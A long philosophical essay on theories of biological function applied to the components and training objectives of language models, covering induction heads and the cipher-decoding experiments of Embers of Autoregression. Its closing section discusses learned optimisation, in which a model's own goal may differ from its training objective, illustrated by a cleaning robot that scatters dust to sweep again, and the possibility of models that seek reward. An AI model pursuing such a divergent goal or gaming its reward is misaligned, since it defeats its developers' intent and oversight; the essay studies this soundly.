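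People can choose which capacity to explain, but whether a part contributes to that capacity is a matter of fact, and Galen was wrong about the wall. Two researchers can likewise choose different capacities when they study an induction head, but choosing a capacity doesn't make the head contribute to it.

The capacity a researcher chooses to explain also determines which components belong to the circuit. Cummins observes that glial cells are certainly part of the brain, but that it is less clear whether they belong to the nervous system or merely support it. The answer depends on whether they have a role in the analysis of how the organism responds to stimuli and coordinates its movements. Suppose a component in a language model only keeps activations within a workable range. Copying would fail without it, but so would everything else the model does. A researcher explaining how the model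 copies might therefore reasonably leave it out.

Cummins argued that some such choice is unavoidable. Hempel tried to avoid it by defining function in terms of the organism's proper working order. Cummins replied that this is circular, because an organism is in working order when it can perform its functions. If "working order" instead means being alive and healthy, the definition gives the wrong results. Some salmon die because their sex organs perform their function, and adrenaline helps overweight people lose harmful fat, though that is not its function. Cummins thought that contribution to the survival of the species would pick out many of the effects that evolutionary biologists call functions, but would not explain why they call them functions.

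### Can a component malfunction?

If having a function requires being able to perform it, then a heart that can no longer pump does not have the function of pumping, so its failure to pump does not seem to be a malfunction. Supporters of selected-effects theories use this to argue that function depends on history.

On Cummins's definition, a head that stays inactive on a text without repetition can still have copying as its function, because a disposition need not show itself all the time. Lasting damage is harder for the definition to handle. Suppose engineers round off a model's weights to save memory, and an induction head can no longer find matching positions. Most people would say that the head has stopped working, but Cummins's definition implies that it no longer has copying as its function.

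Dong and Piccinini report a reply by Brandon Conley, who treats malfunction as failing to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. A heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning because most other hearts do, and anatomists can still recognise it as a heart. This account is harder to apply to attention heads. Heads in the same position in two models may have nothing in common, and researchers identify induction heads by what they do. If they group heads by behaviour, a head that has stopped copying no longer belongs to the group it would be judged against. They could instead compare the damaged head with the same head before the rounding. That fits the example, but it relies partly on the head's history, and it can't show that a head was faulty from the start.

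### Contribution to a goal

Some philosophers define functions by what traits do now, but count only contributions to certain ends. In *Teleological Functions*, Gualtiero Piccinini defends a view he developed with Justin Garson and Corey Maley, on which functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms. Dong and Piccinini list these goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Signalling by neurons contributes to these goals and the heat they produce is incidental, so only signalling is a function. Contributions must be regular, so lucky benefits don't count. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, that does not give headaches the function of saving people from bombs. A trait needs no history of selection to have a function. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, the new trait has a function straight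 away.

On this view a part malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution at the appropriate rate in the appropriate situation. Piccinini admits that the original version had a flaw, which Elselijn Kingma pointed out. A stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini answers that organisms have limited resources and must make trade-offs. The runner's body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently, whereas no trade-off explains the effect of the poison.

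Attention heads face a trade-off too, because a head's attention shares must add up to one. If an induction head gives little attention to a matching position, another position may matter more for the prediction, or the head's weights may be damaged. One has to know what the head's output is supposed to achieve to tell a sensible trade-off from a malfunction.

A finished language model does not grow or reproduce, so its goals would have to come from somewhere else. Piccinini applies his account to artefacts as well as organisms, and its natural extension here is to use the goals of the people who use the model. The same head could then have a function for a lawyer who wants exact quotations but none for a novelist who wants to avoid repeated phrases. This is close to letting the analyst choose the capacity, except that the user chooses it.

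Low loss on ordinary text was a goal of the network's developers, but the finished network does not regulate its loss, and low loss may not be the goal of anyone now using the model. It looks like a more objective goal because one can measure whether copying regularly lowers the loss, and a head that raised it on average would have no function by this standard. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* makes a related complaint about organisms. Calling survival an objective goal only moves the problem, because one still has to explain what makes survival a standard that parts can fail to meet.

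Rabiza suggests that networks are "teleofunctional" mechanisms, defined by their purposes, and that their purpose is to compute. This may be true of a whole network, but it does little to distinguish between its parts. For example, the neurons that lead CLIP to call an apple a phone contribute to what CLIP computes as much as any others do.

### Self-maintenance

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno look for the standard in how living things maintain themselves. On Dong and Piccinini's account of this view, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates nutrients and oxygen, which keep the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Organisms need a constant supply of energy and matter to maintain themselves, so an organism breaks down if its parts stop contributing. A part malfunctions when it fails to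 make its contribution.

A trained network has nothing comparable. If an induction head stopped contributing to the output, neither the head nor the rest of the model would decay. Copying could have a function if the system included the company that runs the model, because good answers bring in customers, whose payments keep the model running. But the company would be maintaining itself, with the model as one of its tools, and any component that pleased customers would have a function in the same way. During training, a component's effects do influence whether its weights persist, but that explanation appeals to the component's history.

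### Functions relative to a perspective

As Garson describes his view, Carl Craver accepts that the function of a whole system is relative to the research community that studies it, and that a part's function is what it contributes to the function the community has chosen. Craver therefore allows mechanisms for heart disease and drug addiction. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* reports that he thinks the world contains only causal relations, with no true functions or standards that parts could violate.

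For a network, then, the researcher supplies the goal. This suits interpretability well, since researchers already study particular behaviours, including failures like CLIP's. It also means that a component can malfunction only by the researcher's standards. If a head stops copying, it has failed relative to the capacity to repeat text, but it may still work well relative to another capacity.

*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver's view of function conflicts with his view that mechanisms really are organised into levels, with parts made of smaller parts. If the choice of function determines which parts are relevant, the levels depend on that choice too. The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which neurons influence one another through electric fields. Its mechanism cuts across the levels that neuroscientists use to explain how neurons signal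 through synapses.

This argument may apply more strongly to neural networks than to brains. Rabiza describes work in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, broke down the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", each a combination of neuron activations. The researchers could choose how many features to look for, and fewer features gave a coarser picture, so the components depended partly on that choice. Two laboratories that disagree about what such a component is for may first have to settle whether they mean the same component.

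## Function as the effect a trait was selected for

Craver lets the people who study a part decide what counts as its success or failure. Selected-effects theorists base that standard on past selection. On their view, a heart is for circulating blood because natural selection favoured earlier animals whose hearts circulated blood. Whether this happened is a historical question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's present interests.

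### Wright's formula

Wright's account, published in 1973, has two conditions. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The second condition excludes effects that only explain how a thing got there. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, but it combines as it enters the blood, not as a result of being there. Supplying energy is a result of its being there, and Wright counted this as oxygen's function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and sees much of the later literature as refining its idea.

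The formula counts too many effects as functions. In *Wright on functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose apparatus has a rubber hose carrying poisonous gas. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can seal it. The leak persists because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak, so the formula wrongly makes releasing gas the leak's function. Boorse also gave the example of a man who stays obese because his obesity keeps him from exercising.

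In both cases a single thing happens to preserve itself. No earlier leaks did better than rival leaks by releasing gas. Selection-based theories exclude such cases by requiring that the effect once gave the things that had it an advantage.

Selection theories also give Wright's "because" a definite meaning. Ruth Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), complains that Wright refused to read "because X does Z" as "because things like X have done Z in the past", which left it unclear how what X does now could cause X to be here now. Selection theorists accept the reading he refused, so on their account no effect has to precede its cause.

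Philosophers usually credit this theory to Karen Neander's 1983 thesis and a 1984 book by Millikan. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, found an earlier version in papers that Goblot, a French philosopher, wrote in 1899 and 1900. Goblot noted that a blood cell binds oxygen, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, but that physiologists call only binding oxygen a function, because only that helps to explain why the cell is as it is.

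### Proper functions

Millikan calls functions of this kind proper functions and distinguishes two ways of having one. An item has F as a direct proper function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items and exists because some of them did F. An item has F as a derived proper function if it comes from a device whose own function is to bring about F and which normally does so by making such items. Caddis fly larvae, for example, build cases out of small stones. The stones are not copies of earlier stones, but they have derived functions because the larva's means of building the case has a history of selection.

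Millikan intends her definition to cover words, customs and tools as well as organs, while Neander's covers only organisms. Neander defines a part's proper function as the effect by which parts of that type helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and thereby caused the genes responsible for the part to be selected.

Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, combine the leading definitions into one. Applied to zebras, it implies that stripes have the function of deterring biting flies if:

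- coat pattern varied in some ancestral populations,
- stripes made flies less likely to bite,
- fewer bites caused some striped zebras to leave more offspring than they would have left without stripes, and
- selection for stripes on account of this advantage influences how common they are now.

This account explains why a trait is there by citing something the trait does. It also distinguishes a trait's functions from its accidental benefits. Garson (2016) notes in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that zebra stripes entertain guests on safari but did not evolve for that reason.

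Cummins objected that an organism has its traits because of the genetic plan it inherited. In a later paper, Garson partly agrees. He suspects that selection explains why stripes are common among zebras but not why a particular zebra has them, which he attributes to inheritance and development. He thinks this is only a small loss for the theory, because biologists who state the function of stripes are usually explaining a fact about zebras in general.

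Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, points out that "selected effect" covers two different theories. On the strong theory, a trait has a function only if it spread or survived because its bearers did better than rivals without it. On the weak theory, it is enough that the trait helped its bearers' ancestors reproduce and that their descendants inherited it. A useful trait that has never had a rival therefore has a function only on the weak theory.

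### A heart that cannot pump

Suppose disease leaves a man's heart unable to pump and a machine keeps him alive. His doctors say the heart is failing to do what it is for, which implies that pumping is still its function. Under Cummins's definition, pumping is no longer its function, because the heart has lost the capacity to pump.

On a historical theory, pumping is still the diseased heart's function, because the disease did not change where it came from. The heart belongs to a line of hearts whose pumping helps to explain why people have hearts. Its inability to pump is therefore a malfunction. The same holds for a heart malformed since birth. Millikan's derived functions allow for this, because a device with a function can produce a defective item when conditions are bad.

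Millikan objects to replies like Conley's, which compare the diseased heart with most other hearts, by asking what makes the diseased heart a heart in the first place. Resemblance is not enough, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. She adds that even typical members of a class may fail to perform their function. Most sperm, for example, never fertilise an egg.

Millikan doubts that anyone can say what "normal conditions" are without appealing to history, so she questions the natural reply that most sperm would fertilise an egg under normal conditions. If normal conditions are the average conditions for the species, then throwing every mouse but one into outer space would make exploding the remaining mouse's main disposition under normal conditions. If they are the best conditions for survival, a mouse's normal conditions include the absence of cats. She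 concludes that the relevant conditions are those in which the ancestors of the trait actually succeeded.

The argument is stronger against theories that make no use of history than against those that use some of it. Christie and colleagues note that Millikan's lines of copies are what biologists call homologues, traits related by descent from a common ancestor. A supporter of causal roles could use descent to decide what counts as a heart, then choose a capacity, such as circulation, to decide what hearts ought to do. Selection singles out pumping from everything else that earlier hearts did, without anyone having to choose a capacity.

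It does not, however, show exactly where malfunction begins. A healthy heart pumps out about 60 per cent of the blood in its main chamber with each beat, while a badly failing one may pump out only 20 per cent. Ancestral hearts presumably varied too, and weak ones still circulated some blood.

### Selection of and selection for

Selection can preserve a trait whose effects did not help it survive. Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy, a closed tube divided by trays whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. The balls inside come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are green. Shaking the tube brings only the green balls to the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through and their colour made no difference.

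Similarly, there was selection of hearts that thump, but the selection was for pumping. Only what a trait was selected for can be its function. In the toy, one could check that the selection is for size and not colour by adding a small red ball, which would pass through, or a large green one, which would not. Checking is harder in nature if two properties have always occurred together, because the survivors will have both.

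Experiments on living animals can help show what a trait was selected for, but they don't settle the question. Tim Caro and colleagues dressed horses in striped coats and found that flies landed on the stripes less often. This is good evidence that stripes deter flies now. For deterring flies to be their function, stripes must also have done so in the past, and this must have affected how many offspring zebras left.

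In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin illustrated the idea of a by-product with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome resting on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces that they called spandrels. Any dome on such arches leaves these spaces, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made them for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the human chin may similarly result from the way different parts of the jaw grow. They accused biologists of dividing organisms into separate traits and then inventing an advantage for each one. A by-product can be heritable and present in every member of a species, so neither property shows that selection favoured a trait for an effect of its own.

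### Traits that acquire new uses

By-products can become useful, as the spandrels did. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a trait that benefits its bearer now but did not evolve for that purpose. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. The gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but Darwin noted that young birds and reptiles, which only need to get out of a broken egg, have them too. Gould and Vrba kept "function" for what a trait evolved to do and called the benefit of an exaptation an "effect".

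This usage implies that feathers are not for flying because they first spread for another reason, which seems odd if flight has kept selection acting on them for millions of years. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 definition avoids the problem by considering only recent selection. On his account, a trait's function is to do F if such traits exist now partly because earlier ones contributed to fitness in the recent past by doing F. An exaptation can therefore acquire a function once selection begins to remove variants that perform the new role badly or not at all.

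The restriction also deals with traits that have lost their use. The kiwi's ancestors could fly, but flying has not recently helped to preserve the kiwi's tiny wings, so flight is no longer their function. The wings may have acquired another function or have none. Christie and colleagues note that selection theorists still disagree about what counts as recent.

A trait can appear by accident, spread for one reason and persist for another. It can also persist because no alternative has appeared or because chance has kept it common. Someone who claims that a trait "is there because it does F" should therefore say whether F explains the trait's spread or its later survival.

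### Selection without reproduction

Most versions of the theory assign direct functions only to things that reproduce or are copied. Garson argues that this restriction is arbitrary. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce more or last longer than its rivals in a population. He calls lasting longer than rivals differential retention.

His main examples are synapses, the points where neurons connect with one another or with muscles. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. The synapses don't reproduce, but they do compete, and the success of one eliminates the rest, so two weeks later only one neuron connects to each fibre.

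Garson also describes experiments on kittens. If one eye is covered from birth, most neurons in the visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and removing the patch later does not reverse this. When both eyes are covered, the neurons remain responsive to both, so disuse alone does not eliminate connections, and the active ones must be driving out the inactive ones. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have acquired the function of carrying visual information, because they survived by carrying it.

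Millikan could say that the synapses have derived functions, since the brain's ability to select among them presumably evolved. Garson thinks this appeal to evolution is unnecessary. The case for a selected-effects theory is that it explains why a trait is there, distinguishes functions from accidents and allows for malfunction, and he argues that differential retention does all three equally well. But he requires competition. Some synapses grow stronger simply because two neurons are often active together, and he thinks this alone creates no new function.

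An obvious objection is that this account assigns functions too widely. Soft rocks on a beach wear away faster than hard ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks do not form a population, because the survival of one makes no difference to the others. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves. Garson replied that members of a population must interact with many others, not just with their neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, he counted 18 pairs in contact out of a possible 45, a ratio of 0.4, which he thought was too low for the rocks to have functions, or at best indicated a very slight degree of function.

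Critics responded with the counterexamples of a rockfall and a rock tumbler, in which every rock can hit every other. Garson's later paper therefore adds the requirement that members of a population affect one another's prospects through their use of shared resources. Synapses meet this requirement because they compete for a place on a muscle fibre, but colliding rocks do not, because they use up nothing that the others need. The requirement also means that anyone who claims that something acquired a function by outlasting its rivals must say what the resource was and how using it affected those rivals.

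### Harvey and Swampman

In the seventeenth century, William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing about natural selection. Wright, Boorse and Nagel argued from this that "function" can't mean "selected effect". Millikan accepts that Harvey did not mean this, but says she is defining what a function is, not what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares her definition to the statement that water is H₂O. Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what makes something a function, just as people could recognise water before they knew its composition.

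Her answer depends on whether functions have a single underlying nature. Millikan acknowledges that this is not guaranteed, since what people called jade turned out to be two different minerals. Neander instead defended the theory as an analysis of a concept. Garson likewise allows that it could be an analysis of how modern biologists use the word "function", in which case Harvey's usage would not count against it.

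In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning destroying him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into his exact double, whom philosophers call Swampman. Millikan discusses a similar double that forms from drifting molecules. Its heart pumps exactly as the original's does, but on her theory it has no function because it has no history. If the heart stopped beating, the double would die, but nothing would have malfunctioned. Theories based on present capacities imply that the double's heart has the same function as the original's.

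Millikan accepts that the double's heart has no function. She thinks that calling it functional would be like taking fool's gold for gold. In the actual world, nothing so complex and well organised exists without a history of selection, so present organisation is reliable evidence of function. It is not what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red is evidence that something is an acid but not what makes it one. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a heart is for something simply because a life depends on it.

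Buller's weak and strong theories also differ over any children who inherited Swampman's type of heart. On the weak theory, their hearts would have a function because his heart helped him to reproduce. On the strong theory, their hearts would have no function until selection had favoured such hearts over some alternative.

### Do selected effects explain traits?

Christie and colleagues challenge what the theory's supporters regard as its main strength. They accept that a selected effect explains a trait when the trait's bearers have a steady advantage over their rivals, but they argue that selection often works differently. One of them, Paul Griffiths, had proposed his own selected-effects definition in 1993.

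They first change the zebra example by letting the flies evolve to specialise in whichever coat pattern is most common. Stripes then reduce bites only while they are rare, and would attract flies if most animals had them. The definition still gives stripes the function of reducing bites, but it leaves out that they did so by being rare, which is the main part of the explanation.

Among the Gouldian finches of northern Australia, red-headed birds are aggressive and take nest holes from black-headed ones. As red-headed birds become more common, they meet one another more often, so they fight more and put less effort into raising young. The population settles at about three black-headed birds to one red-headed bird. The definition implies that the red-headed birds' aggression is for winning nest holes, but this does not explain why only about a quarter of the birds are red-headed.

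The function may even depend on how the population reached that balance. Suppose the population began with only red-headed birds, and then a few black-headed ones arrived. The red-headed birds would leave fewer offspring than their rivals until they had declined to a quarter of the population. Because they would never have had the advantage that the definition requires, their aggression would have no selected-effect function, even though selection produced the final balance.

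Changing environments create a different problem. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. One type of organism has a reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a cautious type has 0.71 in both. The first type has the higher average, 0.75, but growth multiplies from year to year. After one good and one bad year, the first type has changed by a factor of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the cautious type by 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504. The cautious type gradually takes over because of how it does across both kinds of year, so an explanation that mentions only the bad years, when it does better, is incomplete.

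Garson's later paper offers a possible reply. He says that a selected effect only partly explains a trait, and that it helps explain why the trait occurs at all, not why it is universal. In the ruff, a wading bird, about 1 per cent of males look like females, and Garson holds that their unusual features still have functions.

Christie and colleagues think this weaker claim concedes too much. In the finches, red-headed birds could not sustain a population without black-headed ones, so even the existence of red heads depends on how the two types interact. They add that if relevance to the explanation were enough, other theories of function would also qualify. For example, a trait's contribution to an organism's survival is surely relevant to why the trait exists. Even heart sounds might then have a function, because stethoscopes have saved many lives. The stethoscope example is less convincing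 than the finch example, since selection for heart sounds would still require people with more audible hearts to have left more descendants.

Christie and colleagues argue that restricting the theory to traits with a steady advantage would exclude many of the cases its supporters care most about. Millikan and Neander wanted to use functions to explain how signals and mental states represent things. An alarm call helps only if other animals respond to it, and responding helps only if the calls are reliable enough, so the advantage of each behaviour changes as the other spreads.

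## Explaining a network by its training objective

A selected-effects account needs a history of what each part did and why that helped it persist. Hardly anyone has such a history for the parts of a language model, but developers do know what they trained the whole model to do. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should start there. Language models are trained mainly on autoregression, which means predicting the next word, using text from the internet. The paper proposes working out what this task demands and using that to predict where a model will do well or badly. It calls this the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal".

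Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and retrieves them months later. Scrub jays are related to nutcrackers but depend much less on stored seeds. Even without knowing anything about the birds' brains, one would therefore expect nutcrackers to have better spatial memory, and in experiments they do.

### Marr's three levels

The approach draws on adaptationist biology, which explains traits as solutions to problems an animal's ancestors faced, and on the work of the cognitive scientists David Marr and John Anderson. In 1982 Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps by which the system approximates that solution, and the implementation level describes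 the physical parts that carry out the steps.

Bird flight is the usual illustration. The principles of lift and drag apply to every bird, but explaining how some species flap and others soar also requires describing their feathers, muscles and bones.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models, placing the training objective at the computational level and induction heads at the implementation level. In the induction circuit, for example, the problem is to predict text in which phrases recur, the algorithm is to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the implementation is the two heads. Another network might solve the same problem with a different algorithm.

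A description at the computational level therefore doesn't specify how a network works internally. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that developers train networks to approximate symbolic systems such as computer code and mathematics, and that this helps explain the networks' behaviour at the computational level. Such training doesn't show that a network contains symbols or rules.

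### From the problem to predictions

Anderson held that a cognitive system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power define the problem it solves. McCoy and colleagues translate these into the training task, the training distribution (the kinds of text in the training data) and the architecture. For a standard language model, these are next-word prediction, internet text and the transformer.

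A network trained for one task can cause trouble when people use it for another. The human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and walking upright gives people back pain. People crave fat because it was once scarce, and it is now plentiful. The eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Similarly, someone who asks a language model to decode a cipher is using a next-word predictor for a different job.

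The cipher in question is a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it should make no difference whether the message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would make a difference to language models, and they derived this from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input means finding the output that maximises

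P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate decoding fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text, regardless of the message. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every wrong candidate, making the second irrelevant. A trained network's estimates are rarely perfect, so the first factor stays above zero for some wrong candidates, and those that are more probable as text have an advantage.

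For example, GPT-4 once decoded a sentence saying that people's names "were chanted for security reasons" as saying that they "were changed". Suppose, with invented figures, that the coded letters fit "chanted" 20 times better than "changed", but that "changed" is 50 times more probable in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by probability then favours the wrong answer by 50 to 20. If the letters had fitted "chanted" 1,000 times better, the right answer would have been favoured by 1,000 to 50.

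McCoy and colleagues claim that a system that solves this problem imperfectly will tend to make the errors that calculating these two factors would produce. They do not claim that a model calculates the factors.

By the same reasoning, a model should do worse on a rare task than on a common task of equal difficulty, because it was trained on fewer examples of the rare task and so will estimate the first factor less accurately. Improbable inputs should also cause errors, but less often, because networks usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones. The exception is a task that depends on that particular input having appeared in training, such as giving a public figure's date of birth.

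### Eleven tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eleven tasks included decoding ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplying, forming acronyms and reversing lists of words. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made a less probable set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in these altered sentences to make a third set, which was less probable still.

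GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of messages written in a shift cipher with a shift of 13 when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was a low-probability one. When it reversed lists of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

Task frequency also mattered. GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, both of which often appear in explanations of ciphers. It decoded only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, which is rare, though a shift of 2 can hardly be harder in itself than a shift of 3.

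Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order. This suggests that the gap in alphabetical sorting isn't simply due to sorting backwards being harder.

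Input probability usually had a smaller effect, as predicted, though it made a large difference for birthdays. Unexpectedly, GPT-4 did better on ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 than on those with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the web. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training text might differ from the sample in which they had counted ciphers, but they could not check because they had no access to that text.

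A peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The broad pattern held, although Gemini 1.0 showed no effect on the ciphers because it could not decode them at all. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced a well-known saying or quotation, in one case Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian account well, because a model that can extract almost nothing from the coded message has only P(output) to guide it, and famous lines are very probable text.

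### Models trained to reason

OpenAI and others have long since replaced the models these results describe. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, provided a more demanding test. OpenAI had trained it to work through problems in steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to a score for its answers.

Such training has a different objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular algorithms, when they score each answer simply as right or wrong, all push up a quantity of this form:

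*J* = average over prompts *x* of *h*(P(correct answer | *x*))

Here the function *h* increases with the probability of a correct answer, and its exact shape depends on the algorithm. *J* does not favour correct answers that are more common as text. Enough of this training on suitable problems should weaken the sensitivity to probability.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that the effect of probability had weakened in o1-preview but not disappeared. On the cipher task, the model scored 92 per cent on the most probable answers and 47 per cent on the least probable. It did about equally well on the common and rare tasks in the original pairs, but its scores were often so near perfect that a difference might not have shown. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, the model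 was clearly better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. A shift of 13 was also easier for it than a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable sentences.

The model o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, but it generated far more tokens before answering when it used the second letters.

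McCoy and colleagues took these results to support the teleological approach, provided that one considers all the optimisation a model has undergone. On their view, the reasoning training explains the high scores and next-word prediction explains the remaining bias. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the details of either kind of training, and without them the approach could fit almost any result. If the bias had vanished, for example, one could have said that the reasoning training had outweighed the other training.

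Later researchers have used the effect more than they have retested it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) builds a test from common and rare shifts and from English and nonsense words, on the ground that every version requires the same abilities. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better task instructions and reports that they helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they spelled out how to wrap round from one end of the alphabet to the other. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) sets out a more direct way to measure a model's bias, by giving it random letters and asking for the shift. No shift fits random letters better than any other, so a consistent preference must come from the model.

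This work used fairly small or older models, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in the leading models of late 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes some other well-known reasoning failures to a quirk of models that are now obsolete, and his critics accept that failures in older models may not carry over to the newest ones. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for language models than others, so a model that decoded every message perfectly would not refute them. The amount of text the model generated would then be the only remaining sign of difficulty.

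### Why the objective does not give the function of a head

These findings are about the behaviour of a whole model. The experimenters changed the messages and instructions and recorded the answers, but did not look at or alter any component. McCoy and colleagues compare their method to studying the factory that made a box, rather than opening the box or testing it from outside.

The results are compatible with different mechanisms. GPT-4 might have stored the letter pairs for only a few common shifts. Or it might count along the alphabet unreliably, making fewer errors on shifts that were common in its training data. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggested to the researchers that it had a more general method than the other models, even though all of them were trained to predict text.

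A head in a model trained to predict the next word may have a different function, because the loss depends only on the network's final probabilities and training does not score heads individually. In the induction circuit, the earlier head's output predicts nothing by itself and is useful only because the later head uses it. Similarly, a worker on Cummins's assembly line may only tighten bolts, although the line makes cars.

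Describing a head as "for prediction" because it helps the network predict does not distinguish a head that copies from one that tracks grammar, since all useful heads would have that same function. The description would also be false of a head that was merely a by-product of training.

Inferring the training objective from a circuit also fails. Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in a network of unknown origin. Copying from earlier in the text helps a model predict the next word, but it would also help a model trained to fill in blanked-out words or rewarded for quoting documents accurately. The researcher could reasonably guess that the training data contained repetition, but could not tell which objective the developers had used.

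### Purposes, losses, goals and functions

Much of the confusion comes from using "what it's for" or "its goal" to mean four different things. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customer complaints.

- The designer's purpose is what the company wants from the model, which is to settle complaints cheaply.
- The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the average loss on past replies.
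- A goal of the trained model, if it has one, is an outcome that it chooses its actions to bring about, for instance the customer's approval.
- A component's function might be to copy the order number from the complaint into the reply.

The company could sell the same model to novelists, which would change the company's purpose for the model without changing any weights. The company could also have used a different loss for the same purpose. A model that flattered customers might get a low loss and still fail to settle complaints. The head that copies order numbers could work the same way whether or not the model had a goal.

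A designer's purpose can explain why a part is present only if the designer put it there, as the maker of Cummins's sundial did with the rod. The developers of a language model decide how many layers and heads it has, and they include attention heads so that the model can move information between positions. But the weights start as random numbers, so no head is a copier when training begins. The developers' reasons explain why there is a head in that place, but not why it came to copy.

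In ordinary training, developers choose a loss for the whole network and may not know until years later that the network contains induction heads. They could instead add a term to the loss that scores one chosen head on whether it attends to matching positions. If that head became an induction head, their reasons for adding the term would help to explain its role, much as a sundial maker's reasons explain the rod.

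### Whether a model wants what its training rewarded

The gap between the training objective and the model's own goals has received the most attention, because it matters for safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) distinguish things that have been optimised from things that optimise. A bottle cap has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways of doing so. A trained network could likewise have no goal, or it could run a search of its own, directed at some objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this objective need not match the one the developers chose.

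Their reason is that training can only act on what a model does during training. They imagine a cleaning robot whose learned aim is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. While there is dust to sweep, it scores as well as a robot that aims for clean floors. But given the chance, it would scatter the dust so that it could sweep it up again. If the two robots' losses never differed during training, we can't use the loss to determine which one training produced.

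*Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. In the algorithms, reward is a number that determines how the weights change. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, although people often describe it as what the trained system seeks. The quantity *J* in Davis and Recht's analysis is likewise used to adjust the network, but the network need not represent *J*, let alone value it.

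This means we can't infer "the model wants X" from "training rewarded X", but it does not rule out that some model will come to want reward. Such a model, if it knew how to get reward, might do very well in training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris discussed this possibility in late 2025 in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*. They ask which "cognitive patterns", or computations inside a model that influence what it does, would cause actions in training that lead to those same patterns persisting in the deployed model. Like Wright's formula, this explains a pattern's presence by its effects.

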